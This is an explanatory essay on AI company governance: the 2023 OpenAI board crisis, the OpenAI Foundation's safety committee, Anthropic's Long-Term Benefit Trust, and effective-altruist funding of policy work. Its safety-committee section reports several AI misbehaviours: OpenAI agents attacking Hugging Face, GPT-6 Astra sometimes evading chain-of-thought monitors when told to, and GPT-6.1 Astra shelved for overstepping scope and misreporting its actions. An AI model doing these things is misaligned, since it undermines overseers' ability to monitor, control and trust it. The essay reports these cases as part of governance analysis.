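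The attempt to remove her followed a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic and praised Anthropic for delaying Claude. The Decoder reports that Altman allegedly met directors one by one and played their statements off against each other. A chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly criticises the company, but if Altman misrepresented one director's views to another, as the Wall Street Journal's sources suggested, the directors had good reason to doubt everything else he told them.

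In October 2023, two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman and showed the directors screenshots to support their complaints, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). McCauley supported this account in a May 2024 article for The Economist, written with Toner, in which they reported that senior leaders had complained to the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

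Sutskever described his part in a deposition, or sworn testimony before trial, in October 2025. The three independent directors had asked him for a memo, and he wrote 52 pages accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear, because he feared what Altman would do if he learned of it. He also testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which gave him his opportunity.

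The deposition also exposed a weakness in the case. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand knowledge, and he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. Murati had also complained to the board herself, so the memo and the executives' complaints corroborate each other less than they seem to.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted in haste, without giving Altman a chance to answer. 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх* reports that they also concluded that the board had the right to dismiss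 him but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI put Altman back on the board that month and declared "full confidence" in him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shared the full report even with its own staff or explained how it decided that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The objection is fair because the directors who commissioned the review had replaced the people whose decision it examined, and they had to work with Altman. However, the summary attributes the dismissal to distrust of Altman, as Toner and Sutskever do, though it differs from them on whether he deserved that distrust.

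### What the Musk trial left undecided

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman gave a court a chance to test some of this evidence in 2026. Musk claimed that they had manipulated him into giving $38m to a nonprofit and then turned it into a business. The questioning "centered heavily on Altman's integrity", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

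After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. It found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it never decided whether OpenAI had wronged him. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", The Daily Record reports in *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law describes the dispute as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

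Altman won the case, but the verdict did not clear him of the directors' accusations. Musk's claims were about promises to a donor, and even a ruling on them would not have settled whether Altman misled his board in 2023.

### How much the movement's ideas mattered

People who blame effective altruism have some evidence too. Toner and McCauley supplied half the votes for the dismissal, which would have failed without them. Toner's paper favoured Anthropic, which donors from the movement had helped to start. By Sutskever's account, the board talked to Anthropic's leaders on the Saturday after the dismissal about a merger that would put them in charge of OpenAI. He said he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks soon ended.

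During the crisis, Toner also said that the destruction of OpenAI could be "consistent with the mission", which sounded like fanaticism to many employees. She has since explained that she was answering a company lawyer who was trying to intimidate the directors by suggesting that they would breach their duties if the company fell apart. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) also reports her complaint about the lawyer. Toner was right about the structure, because the directors had a duty to humanity and none to keep the business alive, but her remark was still a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the business.

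The dismissal would also have failed without Sutskever, who did not belong to the movement and had started collecting evidence about Altman's honesty long before the vote. D'Angelo did not belong to it either, and Altman's side accepted him on the new board. If the directors had mainly wanted to slow AI down, they would hardly have replaced Altman with Murati, who already ran OpenAI's research and product teams. They would probably also have stopped or delayed a product, which they did not do.

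Fear of AI could still have affected how seriously the directors took Altman's conduct. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes how Dario Amodei came to believe that Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear could endanger humanity, where others might have seen ordinary corporate manoeuvring. Directors with similar fears would need more honesty from a chief executive than directors of most companies would. Distrust was the immediate cause of the dismissal, and there is good evidence for it from people inside and outside the movement. Beliefs about AI probably also made some directors less willing to tolerate Altman's conduct. Nothing published so far shows that effective altruists planned to take over the company.

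### The Foundation's control since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which changed who owns the company and on what terms. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

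The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The company's board can dismiss the chief executive. If it refused to, the Foundation could replace the directors with people who would.

Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the recapitalisation, so the two layers of supervision were less separate than they look. Altman was on both. The only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation also has more to lose than its predecessor had in 2023. Its stake in the company was worth about $130bn in October 2025 and pays for its charitable work, so a crisis that ruined the company would ruin that work too.

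The company's directors must now weigh shareholders' interests alongside the mission, which the 2023 board did not have to do. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and obtained an exception under which the directors may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety or security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk rules would allow.

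The committee was much less independent at first. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter joined the board and the committee that summer, while Altman and some of OpenAI's technical experts were still committee members, according to OpenAI's announcement. According to Morris (2024), Altman left the committee in September. OpenAI also turned it into an oversight body that month, led by Kolter and able to delay a launch.

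### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His links with effective altruism go back at least to his time as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Since 2023 OpenAI had mostly appointed directors from business, law or national security, so Christiano's appointment brought someone close to the movement back into its governance.

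Axios reported that he would join the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can follow its discussions but can't vote there to dismiss Altman or anyone else. He votes at the Foundation, on its committee's safety decisions and on who should sit on the company's board.

Christiano also kept a government post, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. The Foundation states that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents a conflict of interest, since he would otherwise help the government judge OpenAI and its competitors. But the government also can't use one of its most experienced advisers for work he knows especially well. The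 recusals apply only to his government work, so he can still take part in the committee's decisions about OpenAI.

In his statement, Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was encouraged that the other members of the committee took seriously the risk of losing control of AI.

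### What the committee has decided

The committee had several safety matters to consider in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further pauses in training and announces that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it could, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

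That decision was difficult. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor. But Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of bad behaviour. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A committee with the power to halt a release could reasonably have asked for more time.

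It is unknown whether the committee did so. OpenAI presents the pauses and the release as the company's decisions, and neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the committee. The committee has the final say on releasing models such as Astra, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). TechCrunch asked OpenAI what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the incidents, but got no answer. Christiano joined six days after the release, so he had no part in it.

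He was on the committee by 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The model persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier ones did, but Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. CBS does not mention a vote by the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the company's decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

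Under OpenAI's safety framework, a staff group assesses a model's dangers and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide while the committee oversees them. The committee could therefore have examined GPT-6.1 Astra closely and agreed with the staff, or it could have learned of a decision the leaders had already made. The shelving shows that someone at OpenAI was willing to give up a release for safety reasons, but it is not evidence that the committee would overrule Altman if he wanted to go ahead. OpenAI does not appear to have published any decision the committee made in 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the committee works by Christiano's own standard of verifiable results.

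Directors also need reliable information, and Toner says Altman did not give it to the board in 2023. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could work against their developers without being caught. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees.

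The assessors have much less access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An assessor working under these rules might never see anything like Murati's screenshots, which were important evidence in 2023.

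Christiano's warnings have become more urgent. In November 2026 he said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as thezvi reports in *AI #194*. If he thought a model was too dangerous to release, he would have to persuade the rest of the committee to block the release. If Altman resisted, the Foundation could replace the company's directors and have the new ones dismiss him, but like the board in 2023, it couldn't compel the staff to stay.

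## Anthropic's trust and its power over the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people who own no shares in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trustees can't do so directly. All five original trustees had worked for organisations in or close to effective altruism, or led groups that the movement's donors supported. Most have since left the trust. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, under rules that let the founders overrule the trust if enough employees agree.

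### How the trust works

Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to put safety ahead of profit but does not require it. In Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, called this "a flexibility, not a mandate" and knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission. Stockholders normally have the sole right to elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that these arrangements push directors towards profit even when a mistake would harm the public. Anthropic therefore wanted someone other than investors to choose most of its board.

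In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust. The stock carries no claim on profits or assets and generally no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it gives the trustees power over seats on the board. The outside lawyers who designed the trust explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this power would grow in stages, from one of five directors to two and then three. Time reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had already raised enough money to trigger the later stages, so the trust would get its second seat that July and its third in November. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026).

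Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new members since. Anthropic said when Richard Fontaine joined that they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over who supervises it. The trustees must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic also has to notify them before taking certain steps that could significantly change the company.

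Anthropic does not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business. It created the trust for extreme situations, such as when the company has to decide whether to spend longer testing a model for catastrophic risks while a competitor is about to release its own.

The trustees can change these rules with the agreement of either the board or the stockholders. Anthropic also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right the first time.

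The failsafe drew criticism early on. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* asked whether investors could override the trustees. It also included Israel's reassuring statement to Time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so could not contribute to a supermajority. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described investors' power to end the arrangement as a "kill switch". It also reported on a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but had not solved the underlying conflict between profit and mission.

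### What the listing changed

The prospectus for the share sale sets out five classes of stock, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters, from a single share | No |
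| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |

A majority of the seven founders decides how Founder LLC votes, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Even investors who bought every Class A share on the market would have only 49.9% of the vote. Four founders can therefore elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decide shareholder proposals.

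The founders can't fill the trust's four seats by themselves. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they can overrule the trust if they act with the employees, who vote through Class E stock. Anthropic allocates those votes almost entirely by how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. Effective altruists on the staff are more likely than most people to make such pledges, so they may hold a disproportionate share of the votes.

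This makes the trust safer from outside investors than from the people it is meant to supervise. Investors can't outvote the founders, who have kept their company together since 2021. The trust could win a serious fight only if the founders were on its side or at least divided. The founders' special share will expire once most of them have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will then divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust would then be the strongest force in the company.

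Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, and that such decisions might hurt the share price even in the long term. It also acknowledges that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Because the trust controls a majority of board seats, Nasdaq lets Anthropic skip some of its usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance.

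The founders started Anthropic because of existential risk, but thezvi writes that the prospectus mentions it only briefly and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic has reportedly set aside 5% of its stock for a Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth at least $55bn at the offer price of $83 a share. The fund will hold Class N stock, so it will not change the balance of votes.

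### Who the trustees have been

The table gives each trustee's known ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community, sorted by kind.

| Trustee | Term | Position when appointed | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | 2023 to present | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Employment: former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to 2026 at the latest | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Funding: Evidence Action received grants on GiveWell's recommendation |
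| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to 2026 at the latest | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Employment: later became head of CEA |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | Employment: once worked at Bostrom's institute. Funding: Open Philanthropy supported RAND |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Shared belief about AI; former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
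| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Funding: Open Philanthropy supported his think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 to mid-2026, apparently | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | No personal tie known |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Shared belief: endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
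| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Harvard physicist | None known |

Cuéllar seems to have left within months. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has pieced together the trust's history from public announcements, listed only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as trustees after Bernanke joined, and gave no reason for Cuéllar's absence. If Cuéllar did leave, three people briefly had the power to choose most of the board of a company worth about $1tn. Stubbs's appointment brought the number of trustees to four, which still leaves one place empty.

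The trust's links to effective altruism have weakened as its formal power has grown. In 2023 it was reasonable to describe the trustees as friends of the movement. Today Shah is the only trustee known to have worked for an effective altruist organisation, and that organisation mainly evaluates global health charities.

The trust also lost much of its expertise in AI safety. Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest and Christiano because he was joining the government's AI Safety Institute, and the trust went more than a year without replacing either of them. Christiano was the only one of the first five trustees who had made a career of alignment research, and he now helps oversee OpenAI. Kingston thinks the newer trustees are well suited to questions of foreign policy and economic disruption but less suited to questions about losing control of AI systems. Bernanke's praise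 for Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows that he takes that danger seriously, but not that he could judge the quality of a safety test.

### Who the directors have been

| Director | Term | Position | Who chose them | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2021 to present | Chief executive | Stockholders | Shared belief about AI; early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge |
| Daniela Amodei | 2021 to present | President and chair of the board | Unclear since April 2026 | Family: married to Holden Karnofsky |
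| Luke Muehlhauser | Until May 2024 | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy | Not the trust | Employment: Open Philanthropy and, before that, MIRI |
| Yasmin Razavi | 2023 to present | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | Stockholders | None known |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 to May 2026 | Chief executive of Confluent, a data company | Trust | None known |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 to present | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust | None known |
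| Chris Liddell | February 2026 to present | Former finance chief of Microsoft and Trump White House official | Unclear | None known |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 to present | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | Trust | None known |

The trustees have not used their power to put effective altruists on the board. Muehlhauser, the director with the closest professional ties to the movement, left the month the trust made its first appointment. The trust's known appointees are experienced executives with no public record of working on extinction risk. Some effective altruists consider this a failure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the movement's forum, relays a complaint that Anthropic's governance is weak, opaque and too open to investors' influence.

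Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has relevant experience because he runs a company whose products must pass demanding safety trials, but neither man is an AI researcher. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Christiano, and can stop a release. Nobody has reported that Anthropic's committee can do the same.

Unlike the trustees, the directors they appoint have shares in Anthropic. Another Financial Express article on the offering reports that Hastings and Liddell each have 9,410 shares as stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Narasimhan has 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6m. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300m more. Anthropic argues that paying directors in shares brings their interests closer to stockholders', though these sums are small for wealthy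 men.

### Did the trust ever have a majority?

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan was joining the board and that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The board had seven members, so the trust must have appointed four. Three are Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Kingston first assumed the fourth was Liddell, although Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced his appointment. Kingston now thinks Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, which would fit thezvi's remark that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

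The answer matters in a crisis. If Liddell was the fourth, the trust had chosen four directors from outside the company. If it was Daniela Amodei, the trust's majority depended on an executive whose brother the board might need to dismiss.

The majority lasted 38 days, whoever the fourth director was. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. His seat seems to have stayed empty until the listing, since the prospectus gives shareholdings for only six directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust's majority is a majority of the authorised seats. The trustees can therefore restore their majority on the board by filling the vacancy, but until they do, their appointees can't outvote the other three directors.

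If Time's schedule held, the trust could have elected a majority of the board from November 2024, about 17 months before Anthropic said it had done so. The delay could have innocent explanations. Good candidates may need time to resolve conflicts of interest, and trustees who are satisfied with a board have no urgent reason to change it. Trustees could also keep a list of people ready to join in an emergency, but directors who arrive then will know little about the company and will have to rely on its managers to explain what has happened.

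### Marriage, jobs and money

Anthropic's closest remaining tie to effective altruism is Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety rules. He also has options and stock units in the company, which the prospectus counts as part of Daniela Amodei's holding.

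The company's leaders say they don't belong to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and that her impression was that it was outdated. She is the best authority on how she describes herself, and her husband's career does not establish her beliefs. But the denial gives a misleading picture of the company's history, because the Amodeis know the movement from the inside. Her brother was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge and once advised Open Philanthropy.

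Most of the staff do not have these ties. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and many of them probably joined because it is a successful technology company. The founders and some early employees have the long-standing connections, and they also have most of the influence.

Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that all seven of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* repeats the 80% figure in its summary of the prospectus.

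Before the listing, the founders together held about 1.7 billion shares, including options and stock units. These were worth about $141bn at the offer price, so the part they have promised to give away would come to about $113bn. If a tenth of that went to causes popular among effective altruists, it would be more than five times the roughly $2bn that the movement's organisations directed in 2025. The founders each sold about $280m of shares in the offering and can't sell most of the rest for up to a year, so the largest gifts probably won't come soon.

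The public promise names no recipients, so the money may not go to AI safety. If much of it does, researchers who are supposed to judge Anthropic will depend on donors whose fortunes come from the company. Donors can also sometimes keep the votes of shares they give away. Dario Amodei has irrevocable authority to vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already committed to charity.

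A founder who expects to donate four-fifths of her shares still has a reason to want them to be valuable. If she believes each extra billion dollars will save many lives, she may feel that reason more strongly than someone who plans to keep the money. The pledges make greed a less convincing explanation for the founders' decisions, but they do not remove the financial pressure to keep up with competitors.

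### The pledge to pause

The trust's clearest public test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. Semafor reported that month that under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

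Anthropic had a serious argument for the rewrite: if a careful company stops alone, it leaves the lead to less careful ones. The case for joining AI companies in the first place was similar. Karnofsky publicly defended the rewrite when it came out.

But competitors have usually been close behind Anthropic or ahead of it, so a promise with this exception would seldom apply. The old pledge was valuable because it was supposed to bind the company when keeping it would hurt its business. Supporters who had cited the pledge as a reason to trust Anthropic more than its rivals could fairly feel misled, even if they agreed that pausing alone would be unwise.

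The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could comment but had no veto. Six directors were in office on 24 February. The trust had appointed at most three of them, possibly including Liddell, who had joined only 11 days earlier. Even three appointees could not have won a vote against the rewrite, but if they had all opposed it, they could probably have denied it a majority.

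The trustees' advice is unknown. Anthropic has not published their views, and none of them appears to have objected in public. They may have found the argument about competitors convincing, or they may have disliked the change but thought it not worth opposing. After April they could have tried to reverse the change by choosing different directors, but they did not. The trust therefore either agreed to drop Anthropic's best-known safety promise or failed to protect it.

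Anthropic takes the same approach in its prospectus. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow AI development and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow down only if they do too. Anthropic also tells investors that it plans to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Christiano worries about this feedback loop, and any trustee who wanted to stop it would now be opposing the core of the business plan.

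### What would happen in a crisis

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at the company. He said it could not. But if the trust's directors could never remove a popular chief executive against investors' wishes, the trust would be of little use in the emergencies it exists for.

If the trustees learned that Dario Amodei had hidden evidence that a new model was dangerous, they would first need four directors willing to dismiss him. They could fill the empty seat and, if necessary, replace their existing appointees. Those four could then outvote the other three. In theory, this is slower than what happened at OpenAI, where four directors acted on their own, but the trustees could prepare the vote in a few days if they already had candidates.

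If the founders didn't accept the decision, they could seek the employees' support and overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no formal power over the board in 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also vote. The trust would therefore be in a weaker legal position in a dispute with united founders than OpenAI's board was.

The trust would also have some advantages. The trustees have no shares to lose, and they do not work alongside the chief executive on the board, as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did at OpenAI. No single investor has as much power over Anthropic as Microsoft had over OpenAI, because Anthropic buys computing power from several companies and had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments in September 2026. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.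 A long crisis that frightened customers and lenders would put those contracts at risk, and the damage would show in the share price every day.

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it appoints all of its company's directors, not just a majority. But Altman and most of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so Anthropic separates supervisors more clearly from the people they supervise. Compared with the trust, the foundation would probably find it easier to win a legal fight with its company's chief executive but harder to start one.

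At either company, the staff could decide whether a dismissal succeeds. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to a dismissal over safety than OpenAI's were, because more of them joined out of concern about AI. But they would need to see convincing evidence quickly, which OpenAI's directors failed to provide. Trustees with other jobs and no independent staff would struggle to gather that evidence. Critics have suggested that the trust hire full-time staff, including a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not dismiss.

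Dario Amodei could also strengthen the trust without harming the company by publicly promising not to fight a decision by the trust's directors to remove him, and by asking employees not to fight it on his behalf. He does not appear to have done so.

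## Movement members and money in government and policy bodies

Effective altruists and their donors have also tried to shape government policy on AI. They have endowed a research centre, paid fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies, funded an established think tank, backed a bill in California and taken government jobs themselves. Some of this clearly affected policy, though officials have since undone a good part of those changes. There is much less evidence that the donors profited.

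The table lists the main cases. The totals for CSET and RAND combine grants published by Open Philanthropy and by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Horizon figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner presents Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as separate supporters of Horizon, but the money from both came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

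| Body | Money | Known effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $101.9m from Open Philanthropy, 2019–2021 | Former staff helped to design limits on chip exports to China |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows | $2.9m in seed money from Open Philanthropy; $11.8m from Good Ventures in 2023 | Fellows worked on export controls, but nobody has traced a law to them |
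| RAND, a think tank | At least $32m from Open Philanthropy, 2023–2025 | Staff reportedly drafted text for President Biden's order on AI |
| Center for AI Safety | About $10m from Open Philanthropy, 2022–2023 | Its political arm co-sponsored a California bill, which the governor vetoed |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | £100m from British taxpayers, announced in 2023 | Became the institute that tests AI models for the government |
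| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10m from American taxpayers, announced in 2024 | Tested models and wrote guidance, under voluntary agreements with companies |

### Georgetown's research centre and the chip controls

CSET opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it wanted officials to have good advice before AI became urgent. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it could lead to accidents or an arms race. It also worried that heavy regulation of AI could be premature and that CSET might accidentally encourage it.

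Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes government records showing that he brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to work on AI. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher who had argued for restricting chip exports, joined the National Security Council in 2021.

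On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. Semafor has called Buchanan one of the policy's main architects. The export controls are the best-documented case of the movement's money affecting policy, because people from a centre founded with that money helped the government adopt a measure the centre's researchers had recommended.

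However, many officials wanted to hold back China's military technology for reasons unrelated to extinction. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny sat on that commission, so its advice was not wholly independent of CSET, but most of its members had no known tie to effective altruism.

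The controls also fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's stated views, since they aimed to preserve the superiority that it thought officials overvalued. Many effective altruists still came to support them, because a government that controls the supply of chips can limit who trains powerful models. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration to keep them. But in May 2025 the administration rescinded a broader rule that Biden had issued in his last days in office, and it has since allowed sales of some advanced chips to China.

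Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump has hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion does not show that the donor dictated it.

### Fellows in Congress

Congressional offices have few staff who understand AI and little money to hire more. Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge, pays them, and places them in offices that want help. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, mostly through Horizon.

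*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, relied on three senators to help him prepare AI legislation, and that each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to distant risks and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately.

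Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. The Washington Examiner counts nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls. That source is not neutral, but some fellows have published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

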